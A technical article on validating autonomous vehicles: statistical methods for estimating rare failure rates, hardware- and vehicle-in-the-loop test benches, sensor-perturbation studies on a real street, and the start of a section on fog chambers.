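Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the search as including the probability of the whole path in its cost function. In a version for cars, a learning program controls a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors at every time step. It receives a reward for a collision and a penalty for every improbable step. It learns by reinforcement, repeating the scenario many times and shifting towards the choices that brought more reward.

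The penalty usually comes from the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the sensor error at each step follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An error of x then adds a penalty of x²/2. Over ten steps, a single error of 4 standard deviations gives a total penalty of 8, while an error of 1 standard deviation at every step gives 5. If both paths lead to a collision, the one with ten small errors ranks higher in the search because its probability density is e³, or about 20, times as high. Engineers would probably learn more from that path too, since a sensor that is slightly wrong for a second is more plausible than one wild reading.

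None of these searches yields a failure rate, because the program deliberately chooses runs close to failure. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) found 571 failures in 999 runs of a runway detector, or 57 per cent, but estimated a failure rate of 0.58 per cent under the conditions they expected in operation.

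Searches also return many cases that engineers can't use. A program rewarded only for collisions may make a pedestrian sprint sideways into the car, which no car could avoid and hardly anyone would do. Penalizing improbable steps reduces this problem, but only to the extent that the probabilities are realistic. If the model treats each tenth of a second as independent, it may give too high a probability to a pedestrian jittering back and forth in a way nobody walks.

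An optimiser that has found one way to make the car crash scores higher by refining it than by starting afresh, so it tends to produce near-identical cases, and a hundred reported failures may all come from one fault. Restarting the search from different points helps, as does penalising cases that resemble earlier failures. The team should count distinct causes, since the number of failures depends mostly on how long the search ran.

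### How many runs plain sampling needs

To estimate a failure probability p by plain sampling, the team draws N scenarios from the expected conditions and divides the number of failures by N. The variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing its square root by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

δ ≈ 1/√(Np)

so the team needs N = 1/(pδ²) runs. For a relative error of 10 per cent, that makes 100/p, enough to see about 100 failures. When p is one in a million, the team needs 10⁸ runs. If each run takes ten seconds, a thousand machines finish in about 12 days. At one in a billion, they need 32 years. The 10 per cent is also only one standard deviation, so the true rate can easily lie 20 per cent away from the estimate.

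The accuracy of plain sampling doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the failure region, as Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation*. The same formula applies whether the conditions that cause failures form one region or many separate ones. Every faster method gives up this advantage. With plain sampling, a team can also tell when it has seen too few failures, because it counts them.

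### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more of the dangerous conditions than operation would produce and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability density of condition x in operation, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the integral of F(x)p(x). For any other density q(x) that is above zero wherever failures can occur,

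∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so the team draws N conditions from q, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by N.

Suppose dense fog occurs on 1 per cent of trips, and the team simulates it in half of 1,000 runs. A failure in fog has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one in clear air has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car fails in 50 of the 500 foggy runs and in no others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or one per thousand trips. A single failure in clear air would add almost two per thousand, roughly tripling the estimate. Importance sampling is accurate when the failures have similar weights, but its estimates vary widely when a few heavily weighted failures can turn up by chance.

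A toy case shows how much it can save. Let x be a standard normal variable, and let the system fail when x exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. Plain sampling needs about 10⁸ draws for 10 per cent error. Now draw from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead. The weight of a failure becomes

p(x)/q(x) = e^(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

Half of the draws now fail, with weights of 1.3 in 100,000 at the threshold and about one in ten million at x = 5.75. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that puts the average squared weight at 6.4 times the square of the failure probability. Subtracting 1 leaves a variance of 5.4 in the same unit, so a relative standard error of 10% requires 5.4/0.1², or about 540 draws. Plain sampling would need about 180,000 times as many, but this reduction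 depends on having known where the failures were.

### When the sampling misses a failure region

Suppose the system also fails when x is below −4.75, and nobody knows it. The true failure probability is then two in a million. The team still draws around 4.75, and the chance that a given draw lands below −4.75 is about 10⁻²¹, so it will report one in a million, with a calculated error of 10 per cent. The estimate is still right on average, because such a draw would carry an extremely large weight. But the team will practically never see one, and it cannot tell from its results that half the failure probability is missing.

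Beck and Zuev saw the same thing in a simulation of Lorenz's equations for fluid convection with a random force added. The system failed if it left a given region, which the force could cause in two opposite ways. They ran each method 100 times.

| Sampling | Average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0034 | 17% |
| Around a randomly found failure and its mirror image | 0.0032 | 132% |
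| Around the most probable failure found and its mirror image | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Around the most probable failure found, on one side only | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

The method that missed half the failures gave wrong estimates with the smallest spread, so a team that chose its method by precision would have chosen that one.

Learned proposals can make the same mistake. The cross-entropy method draws samples from a density q, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new q to them and repeats. In one of Arief and colleagues' examples with two failure regions, using a single bell curve gave an estimate about 50 per cent too low, although its reported error was mostly under 5 per cent. A mixture of two bell curves did well, but a tester rarely knows in advance how many curves are needed.

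Mixing some ordinary conditions into q is a common safeguard. If a tenth of the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the worst-case variance. But this does little to reveal a missed region. In the toy case, 54 of the 540 draws would come from ordinary conditions, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.75 is about one in 18,000.

Arief and colleagues aim for an upper limit on the failure probability that holds even if testing misses a failure region. After a first batch of tests, they count a condition as safe only if it is milder in every respect than some test the system passed. Everything else counts as failure, and a neural network smooths the boundary between the two. In the example with two regions, the limit was above the true probability in every setting. The method assumes that every condition harsher than a failing one also fails. The limit could be too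 low if this is false, as with a detector that fails in light fog but recovers in thicker fog when the fog lamps come on.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap to a pedestrian.

The team first draws, say, 1,000 scenarios from the expected conditions and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. If the largest gap among these is 6 metres, the chance of a gap below 6 metres is about one in ten. From each of the 100, the team then makes nine more scenarios in sequence, slightly changing the conditions each time. It accepts a change according to how probable the new conditions are in operation, and keeps the old scenario if the new gap is above 6 metres. The resulting 1,000 scenarios represent the part of ordinary driving in which the gap is below 6 metres.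 The 100 with the smallest gaps set the next threshold, perhaps 4 metres, and the chance of a gap below that is about one in a hundred. The team repeats this until at least a tenth of the runs at some level are collisions.

For a failure probability of one in a million, subset simulation takes six levels and 5,500 runs. By Beck and Zuev's formula, the relative error would be almost 50 per cent, because scenarios descended from the same parent resemble each other. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 130,000 runs, still about 800 times fewer than plain sampling. The advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. The method also works with many uncertain inputs, where importance sampling often becomes inaccurate. In Beck and Zuev's tests, importance sampling worked well with 10 random inputs, but its estimates fell far below the true value as the number of inputs approached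 100.

Again, the weakness is that the early levels can overlook a failure region. Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian either because it brakes late, which shows up as a shrinking gap, or because it fails to detect someone in a dark coat, which gives no warning. The first threshold keeps the late-braking runs and may discard nearly all the runs that would have led to a missed detection. In the example from Arief and colleagues, a form of subset simulation gave an estimate 30 to 40 per cent too low.

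### Proposals that depend on the state

In importance sampling, the weight of a scenario with 200 time steps is the product of 200 ratios, one per step. If each ratio is 5 per cent too high, the product is about 17,000 times too high. This is the main reason the method works for a threshold on one number but works poorly for a drive or a flight.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a neural network that takes the system's current state, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. Training shifts these outputs towards the disturbances that occurred in failing or nearly failing runs. The network learns to push the pendulum left when it leans left and right when it leans right, so one network covers both ways of falling.

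The method was tested on four simulated systems, with ten repetitions of 50,000 runs each. The table gives the average size of the error relative to the reference rate.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
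| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method's pendulum result is another case of a missed failure region, because the method sampled falls to one side only. Plain sampling would need roughly 20 to 180 times as many runs to match the state-dependent proposals, depending on the system. The reference rates came from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, these contain only about 200 failures, which gives the reference itself an error of about 7 per cent, so the 6 per cent error in the table can't be distinguished from zero.

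The network's choices can also show engineers how a system fails. The F-16's controller first levels the wings and then pulls up, and the network learned to falsify the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. But none of the four tests included a camera or a learned detector. The aircraft that faced a single intruder perceived it perfectly, and the car used a simple formula to keep its distance. The gains might be smaller for a system whose errors depend on an image.

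### Dense reinforcement learning

In 2023, Feng and colleagues addressed the same problem of long scenarios in road traffic. Almost no moments in ordinary driving affect whether a crash follows, so a program that trains on all of them picks up mostly noise. Their dense reinforcement learning method removes the uncritical moments from the training data and connects the critical ones.

The program controls the cars around the vehicle under test. Most of the time these cars drive like ordinary traffic, with probabilities fitted to recordings of human drivers, and they become aggressive only at critical moments. The weight changes only at those moments, so it is a product of few ratios and the estimate stays stable. Feng and colleagues reported evaluations between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. That range applies to crashes caused by other drivers' behavior. For rain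 or glare, a team would first need an equally good model of how these vary over time.

### Surrogate models

If each run takes a lot of time or computation, a team can fit a fast statistical model to the results it has and use it to predict the rest. Moss and colleagues did this for the runway detector, a neural network that processes camera images. They varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane, and counted every missed runway as a failure.

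Moss and colleagues used a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which predicts a failure probability for every combination of angle and distance, with an uncertainty for each prediction. They cycled through three rules to choose the next images. The first picked points where the surrogate was uncertain, the second refined the predicted boundary between failure and success, and the third sampled from the predicted failure region. All three favoured conditions that are common in operation, although the first two did so less over time. After 999 runs, they evaluated the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points and weighted each by its probability in operation.

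The estimated failure rate of the runway detector settled at 0.58 per cent after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs and needed about 17,000 runs to reach 10 per cent error. On three artificial two-input problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1 per cent. The detector's true failure rate is unknown, however, so the 400 runs show that the estimate had stabilised but not that it was accurate.

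The test also varied only two inputs. With fog, sun position, roll and runway markings added, a grid of 500 steps per input would need more than 10¹⁶ points, so the team would have to sample the surrogate instead of evaluating it on a full grid. A larger problem is that the surrogate's predictions between tested points depend on nearby conditions giving similar results, so the estimate misses a narrow patch of failures between two successful tests. Moss and colleagues recommend flying a safe selection of the simulated cases and comparing the results.

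### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

The calculated error of importance sampling is itself an estimate, and the toy case showed how badly it can mislead. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence 1 − β, however poor the guess about where failures lie. They draw a share α of the conditions from the suspected failure region and the rest from ordinary operation, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). The limit is

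Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a height of 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above it and never exceed 1.5 metres. The true failure rate was about 0.0137. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the method gave an upper limit of 0.0138 on the failure rate, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. The limit remained valid even though the region suspected of containing the failures had left some out.

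A failure rate above 1 per cent is hardly rare, though, and plain sampling needs only about 7,300 runs to estimate it within 10 per cent. In the other test, a car braking behind another, the failure rate was 0.85 per cent. For rarer failures, the last term of the formula dominates. At 95 per cent confidence and with α = 0.15, as for the quadrotor, this term is about 10/N. If the failure rate is one in a million, then with a million runs the term is ten times the failure rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate takes 10⁸ runs, the same as the earlier figure for plain sampling.

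Because the formula doesn't rely on the guess being right, it has to allow for possible failures in ordinary conditions that no run has encountered. To get a tight limit on a very rare failure from few runs, a team has to assume something about where failures can occur and defend that assumption. Arief and colleagues, for example, assume that harsher conditions are never safer.

### The probability of the conditions themselves

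All of these methods use p(x), the probability of each condition in operation, without checking it. Delecki and colleagues note that it typically comes from real-world data or expert judgement. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. They write that their estimated failure rate depends largely on such assumptions and that flight data would improve them.

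Suppose the detector failed only above 4.5 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, that happens on 0.13 per cent of approaches, and with 0.6 degrees it happens on 0.62 per cent, almost five times as often. The effect is stronger for rarer failures. In the toy case, a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 makes the failure nearly eight times as frequent, and even 1.01 raises its frequency by a quarter. Estimating a standard deviation to within 1 per cent takes about 5,000 independent observations, and the failure rate calculated from it still depends on the bell shape holding far beyond anything observed. Running the simulator longer does not correct errors in the standard deviation or the assumed shape.

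When a team can count how often a rare condition occurs, the precision of its estimate is limited by the number of real occurrences, not the number of simulated runs. If a city had four large power cuts in ten years, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten per decade. If such outages account for nearly all failures of some kind, the estimated failure rate is uncertain by the same factor, even if the simulator is perfect. The team also has to count outages rather than dark junctions, because a single outage can darken hundreds of junctions, and treating each as a separate observation would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

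Dependence between conditions is easier to overlook than a wrong frequency. Suppose the traffic lights are out at one junction in 10,000 at any given moment, and 100 robotaxis are each at a different junction. A fire at one substation can put out the lights facing 20 of them within a minute. A model that treats the junctions as independent would put the chance of 20 cars facing dark lights at once below 10⁻⁵⁰, so no sampling method would ever simulate it.

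Sensor errors can persist, as when a water drop stays on a camera lens from frame to frame. Many simulated tests draw a new error at every time step because that is simple to program, so a team should measure how long real errors last before trusting a failure rate that depends on them.

Importance sampling lets a team check how a wrong p(x) affects the estimated failure rate. If the team stores each condition, its density under q and the outcome, it can recalculate the rate for another p(x) without running the simulator again. It can try a wider spread of approach angles, ten outages per decade instead of four, or sensor errors that persist for a second. The recalculation works only where the original runs were dense enough, so the team should include pessimistic conditions in q from the beginning. If the rate ranges from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand across these choices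 of p(x), the team should report that range, even if each estimate has a small statistical error.

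## Testing on the real computer and in the real vehicle

A simulated test can run on any computer, and many simulators wait for the driving software to respond. In a car, the software runs on a specific computer with limited power and cooling, and the next image arrives whether or not the software has finished processing the last one. Hardware-in-the-loop tests include that computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests include the whole moving car.

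### What the car's own computer changes

An image passes through several programs before it becomes a brake command. Many research cars connect these programs with ROS 2, open-source software that carries messages between the parts of a robot. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how ROS 2 adds delay at each step as it converts, packs, sends and unpacks a message. The order in which the computer runs the programs also affects the delay. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) reports a test on a Raspberry Pi with a simulated version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Getting from a lidar scan to the collision check took 2.6 times as long with the default ROS 2 scheduler as with the proposed replacement.

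The average delay can look harmless even when the slowest cycles are dangerous. Suppose the software takes 80 milliseconds on average but 300 in one cycle out of 100. At ten cycles a second, a slow cycle occurs about every ten seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres during a slow cycle, compared with about 1 metre during an average one. The team should therefore set a limit for the slowest 1 per cent of cycles as well as for the average.

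Some messages arrive too late to use or never arrive. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results from a bench where the simulator CARLA sends camera images over Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The Jetson runs the driving software and returns its commands to the simulator. The bench delays some images, and any that arrive too late for the perception network count as lost. The table gives the share of simulated drives that succeeded.

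| Camera images lost | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

As with the repeated frames described earlier, an accuracy test on single images can't reveal this problem. Yuan and Kurdahi do not say whether the losses came singly or in bursts. At ten images a second, ten separate losses each delay the next image by a tenth of a second, but ten in a row delay it by a whole second.

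Compression can also affect one component far more than another. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) found in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* that heavy JPEG compression usually reduced the accuracy of object detectors by less than 2 per cent. The steering network in the street study described below turned too sharply at three of five levels of JPEG compression and failed to finish the route.

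To make a network run fast enough on its chip, engineers often store its numbers with 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. If these cover the range from −8 to 8, they lie about 0.06 apart. Rounding changes a signal of 0.3 inside the network only slightly, but if fog weakens the signal to 0.03, it rounds to zero. Engineers choose the range using sample images, so a value that only glare produces may fall outside it.

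Karimov and colleagues found that converting the largest detector they tested to 8 bits lowered its average precision by 3 points on clean images (from 55 to 52) and by about 6 points on images with medium noise. A team therefore can't assume that the loss measured on clean images also holds in bad conditions. The smallest detector lost 7 points on both clean and slightly noisy images. Including degraded images among the calibration samples helped the largest detector against noise, but hardly changed most of the others. With 16 bits, accuracy stayed practically the same.

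Shrinking a network does not always make it faster either. On the graphics card that Karimov and colleagues used, the 8-bit detectors were no faster than the 16-bit ones. *CrowdCC* measured speed on a Jetson, where four of 26 crowd-counting networks ran more slowly with 8 bits than with 16. It measured accuracy on a data-centre graphics card, for which the software had compiled the networks separately. A test team should measure accuracy on the car's own chip, with the compiled version that will be in the car.

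Processors lower their clock speed when they get too hot, and *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) cites experiments in which variable clock speeds lengthened the delay from input to output. Suppose a network needs 40 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers one every 50. If heat cuts the clock speed to 60 per cent of normal, the network needs 67 milliseconds and has to skip one image in four. A bench test of a few minutes at room temperature would not reveal this. The team should run the computer under full load at the highest temperature expected in its compartment until the processor's temperature stops rising, and log the clock speed and the delay.

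### Where the signal enters the bench

In a car camera, light passes through the lens to the image sensor. A chip sends the data down a cable, and a second chip unpacks it for the image processor. A test bench can replace the signal at several points along this chain.

| Injection point | Real parts in the test | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the lens or antenna | The whole sensor and everything after it | Brightness, depth and complex echoes that the bench cannot produce |
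| At the sensor's data link | Image processing, fault checks, driving software | Lens, image sensor, dirt and water in front of them |
| In software | Driving software on its own computer | All of the above, plus image processing and faults on the link |

The team can inject the signal in front of the lens by pointing the camera at a monitor. According to *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems*, the monitor should refresh at least twice as fast as the camera records, and nothing may reflect in the screen. Marc Haselhoff, who manages test systems at the simulation company IPG Automotive, told AutoSens that this method works surprisingly well for many functional tests, but that a display can't produce the contrast of real sunlight. His company has an interest in selling the alternative, but a high sun is indeed millions of times brighter than a monitor, so a monitor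 can't test glare. The setup does let the team put real water or dirt on a pane of glass in front of the lens.

For radar, a target simulator takes the place of the monitor. *A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors* explains that the simulator receives the radar's signal, changes its strength, delay and frequency, and sends it back. A delay of 333 nanoseconds makes an object appear at 50 metres. For a radar at 77 gigahertz, a frequency shift of about 5 kilohertz adds an approach speed of 10 metres per second. The simulator represents an object as a few reflecting points, whereas a real lorry reflects from many surfaces. But the radar's cover is real, so the team can wet it or coat it with slush.

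At the data link, the bench replaces the image sensor's output with a simulated signal. dSPACE, which sells such equipment, describes adding pixel errors or dirt to the simulated raw data before they reach the camera's image processor. The signal also has to pass the car's fault checks. As NI's *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* explains, the control unit must check the image sensor and the video stream in real time and give up control safely if either fails. If the simulated signal lacks the data for these checks, the control unit may report a broken camera. If the team then switches the checks off to get the bench running, it no longer tests them.

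*Autonomous Driving Monocular Camera Calibration Based on Camera Raw Data Injection* (2022) compares a bench of this type with a real car that used the same perception computer. For stationary objects in the nearest three lanes, the bench and the car reported distances that were over 90 per cent similar on average. An 8 per cent difference would still be about 3 metres for an object 40 metres away, which matters when testing whether the car stops in time.

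Injection in software is the cheapest method and needs no special equipment. The tool in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this method, altering camera images after the camera has processed them. Making the change that late can matter a good deal for altered weather, because a real camera also changes its exposure and noise reduction in fog or darkness. The tool's severity levels have not yet been calibrated against sensors with real damage.

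Whichever point the team chooses, the bench runs in real time. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes per test, including set-up, so 1,000 tests take 200 hours. A search for rare failures can easily require a million runs, which would take one bench 23 years. It therefore makes sense to search in a simulator and repeat the failures and near-failures on the bench.

### Keeping the clocks aligned

The simulator and the car's computer each have a clock. If the clocks' rates differ by 50 parts per million, they drift 0.18 seconds apart in an hour, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres in 0.18 seconds. The software may then place objects wrongly or discard images as too old, and the team would blame the perception software for an error in the test bench.

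The test team makes one clock the master and synchronises the others to it over the network. Each simulated image carries the time at which a real camera would have taken it, and the test bench sends it after the delay a real camera would add. Camera and lidar data for the same moment have to come from the same simulated state. The team also logs when each message leaves and arrives. If the simulator cannot finish an image in time, the run is invalid, because a real camera keeps taking images as the car moves.

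Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked the timing of their set-up before testing a small model car. Over 5,000 samples, the simulator needed about 12.5 milliseconds per image and the driving software 15 to 20, well within the 50 milliseconds between camera images. The car received a command every 50.5 milliseconds, and they observed no lost messages.

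### Tests with a moving vehicle

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty site while its software reacts to simulated objects. A tracking system measures the car's position and sends it to a simulator, which calculates what the sensors would detect from there. The software responds, the car brakes or steers, and its new position goes back to the simulator. The test includes the real behaviour of the tyres and brakes, including their delays, without endangering pedestrians.

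The simulator can replace the sensor data completely or only add objects to the real data. To add a virtual pedestrian to a camera image, the computer draws it over the real pixels. For lidar, it compares the real and virtual distances in each direction and keeps the shorter one. An error in the car's measured position or heading shifts the virtual objects. A heading error of half a degree shifts a pedestrian 40 metres away by 35 centimetres to one side.

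Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared both methods with pure simulation and with reality. Their model car drove around an indoor track with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. One driving system was a network that steered from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

| Test | Steering network, failed runs | Depth-sensor system, failed runs |
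|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Real car, virtual objects added to real data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Real car, real obstacles | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

The steering network did worse in simulation than in reality, probably because it had learned only from real images and the simulated ones were too unfamiliar. The other system did better in simulation because it had trouble with real sensor data, and the simulated data was too clean. When it received the exact obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality. In a second room, however, the steering network failed in all three real runs and all three mixed runs, but in none of the simulated ones.

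A difference between two and four failures in eight runs could easily be chance. The mixed tests agreed well because most of each image was real and only the obstacles were artificial. Artificial rain changes every pixel, so a mixed test in rain depends on the rain model almost as much as a simulation does.

Full-size cars can also drive on rollers in a laboratory. *Study on Full Scale Testbench Based Vehicle In The Loop Simulation Testing* describes such a bench, which imitates the steering forces and sends lidar and camera data to the car through a single Ethernet connection. On rollers, the wheel sensors can read 50 km/h while the motion sensors detect no movement, so the bench has to simulate the motion signals too.

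### From recorded data to a real street

The most extensive comparison of tests on recorded data with tests in a real car is *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, which Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco published in July 2026. They tested 72 ways of altering camera images or lidar scans. Of these, 56 ran fast enough to use in a moving car, and the researchers applied them while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself at 20 km/h on a public street. The street is 450 metres long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the lane.

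The researchers tested two driving systems. The first is a small steering network based on DAVE-2, a 2016 design also used in the earlier simulator study of image perturbations. The second, Autoware Mini, uses fixed geometric rules to group lidar points into obstacles, then plans a path around them. The lidar results therefore concern a conventional component, not a learned one.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco tested each perturbation in up to three stages. They first applied it to a 128-second recording and measured how far the output moved from the output on unaltered data. They then replayed recorded data on the car's computer to see whether the perturbation ran fast enough. If it did, they applied it while the car was driving. Including the retraining tests, they ran over 740 test executions, of which 119 were drives with perturbations and 30 were drives for the retraining.

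Each camera perturbation had to finish within 33 milliseconds and each lidar perturbation within 200, before the next image or scan arrived. Five camera perturbations were too slow on average. The study lists 41 camera perturbations but counts its results out of 42. Six of the 31 lidar perturbations were also too slow on average, and five more exceeded the limit in their slowest cases. Two published snow models for lidar took 22 and 36 seconds per scan, and a third took 0.9 seconds. The excluded camera perturbations included fog and falling rain, so the car never drove with either applied to its camera images. The timing test lasted only ten seconds per perturbation, too short for the computer to heat up fully.

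To replace the slow lidar models, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco wrote a much simpler one. It keeps a point at distance d with the probability

P(d) = e^(−αd)

and deletes it otherwise. It also adds some false echoes close to the car. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82 per cent of the points at 10 metres survive, 37 per cent at 50 metres and 14 per cent at 100. The calculation takes less than 2 milliseconds per scan on average.

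This substitute is a new perturbation, not a faster version of the slower models. On the recording, the system kept 89 per cent of its detections in the substitute's snow, but only 35 and 43 per cent in the two slowest snow models. The substitute's fog was harsher than the slower fog models, and it deletes points at random, whereas real fog produces a fairly sharp distance limit. The value of α does not correspond to a measured visibility, so a failure at the second of the three levels can't be converted into a weather limit for the car.

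### How the recorded results compared with the drives

Of the 36 camera perturbations that were fast enough, 15 made the car fail at one or more severity levels. Of the 20 for lidar, 16 did, and six of those made it fail even at the mildest level. The table compares some camera results. The error is the mean squared difference in steering-wheel angle on the recording, in radians squared, averaged over the five levels.

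| Camera perturbation | Error on the recording | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too unstable to start at levels 2 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at level 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (stretched contrast) | 0.65 | Completed at level 5, with very unsteady steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too sharply at levels 3 to 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Turned too sharply at levels 3 to 5 |
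| Snow | 0.21 | Completed at level 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Turned too sharply at level 5 |
| Impulse noise | 0.10 | Completed at level 5 |

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between camera error on the recording and failure rate on the street was 0.56, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.64. It was 0.40 for the share of lidar detections lost, with a range of 0.16 to 0.61. Recorded data therefore give some idea of which perturbations are dangerous, but a team can't use them to discard the ones that appear harmless.

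None of the five worst camera cases on the recording was among the five worst on the street, but this is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems. The 119 drives come to about one for each perturbation and level tested. If each drive is scored only as a success or a failure, more than 30 camera cases tie for the worst score, and the worst five depend on how the ties are broken. The correlation is better evidence, although it is also uncertain with about one drive per case.

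The order of the drives may also have hidden failures. The car drove with each perturbation at the highest level first and tried lower levels only if it failed. Three camera perturbations had their largest effect on the recording at a low or middle level. The car completed the route with each of these at the highest level, so it was never tested with them at the lower levels, where it might have failed.

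### How a small average error can put the car off the road

The average error on a recording depends on the size of the errors but not on their order. If the steering wheel is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) too far to the left for 3.6 seconds of a 128-second recording, the mean squared error rises by 0.0025, far less than most of the perturbations in the table add. In a car with a steering ratio of 15 and 2.8 metres between the axles, this steering error turns the front wheels by about one degree. At 20 km/h, the car travels 20 metres in that time and, unless the network corrects the error, drifts 1.4 metres sideways, which is enough for a collision on a street with parked cars.

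A steering error that switches between left and right with every image has the same mean squared error as an equally large error that stays on one side, but the car hardly leaves its path. A persistent error is much more dangerous, and a perturbation that hides the same part of every image, or shifts all its colours, can easily cause one.

The drift then changes the input. When the vehicle is 1.4 metres off its path, the camera records a view that is rare in the training data, and that view is also perturbed. The network may correct too late or too strongly. This second error never occurs in an open-loop test.

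The lidar system failed in another way. During real drives, it briefly lost parked cars and then detected them again, which Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco think kept the planner from settling on a path. In the runs that succeeded, the system still detected at least 94 per cent of the vehicles within 5 metres on average. At five scans a second, missing 6 per cent means losing a given car about once every three seconds. Such gaps barely lower the average on the recording, but the planner may steer back towards the parked car each time.

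### Retraining with altered images

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco then trained the steering network further on its original images plus one copy of each, altered with a randomly chosen perturbation and level. They drove the full street alternately with the old and new versions, three times each per condition. The mud, glare, wet road and raindrops in these drives were real.

| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Retrained network, completed runs |
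|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network completed twelve runs across the four bad conditions and the original completed one, a difference too large to be chance. The result for any single condition is much less certain, because a network that fails half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of completing three runs in a row. The altered images did not closely resemble the real disturbances, so varied training images seem to help even when they imitate the weather crudely. The retrained network also kept closer to the normal path in ordinary conditions, so part of the gain may come from the additional training. A control network trained further on unaltered images would have shown whether it did.

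Both versions were trained in autumn and tested in winter on the same street. The parked cars had changed, but the kerbs, houses and curves had not. The retrained network may have learned to handle mud and glare in general, or only to recognise this street through them. Driving the same car on a second street, with mud on the windscreen, would help show which.

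## Weather chambers, wind tunnels, proving grounds and road tests

The Volkswagen in the previous section never drove with fog in its camera images because the software that added the fog was too slow. A weather chamber puts real droplets between the camera and the pedestrian dummy, so testers don't have to model how fog affects the sensor. But the hall is short, the vehicle must move slowly or stay parked, and the droplets may differ from natural ones.

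### Making fog and keeping it steady

Fog chambers spray water through fine nozzles until droplets fill the hall. The droplets settle, evaporate and stick to the walls, so operators have to keep adding more. The French public agency Cerema runs a well-documented chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, 30 metres long, 5.5 wide and 2.2 high, where it controls visibility and droplet size.

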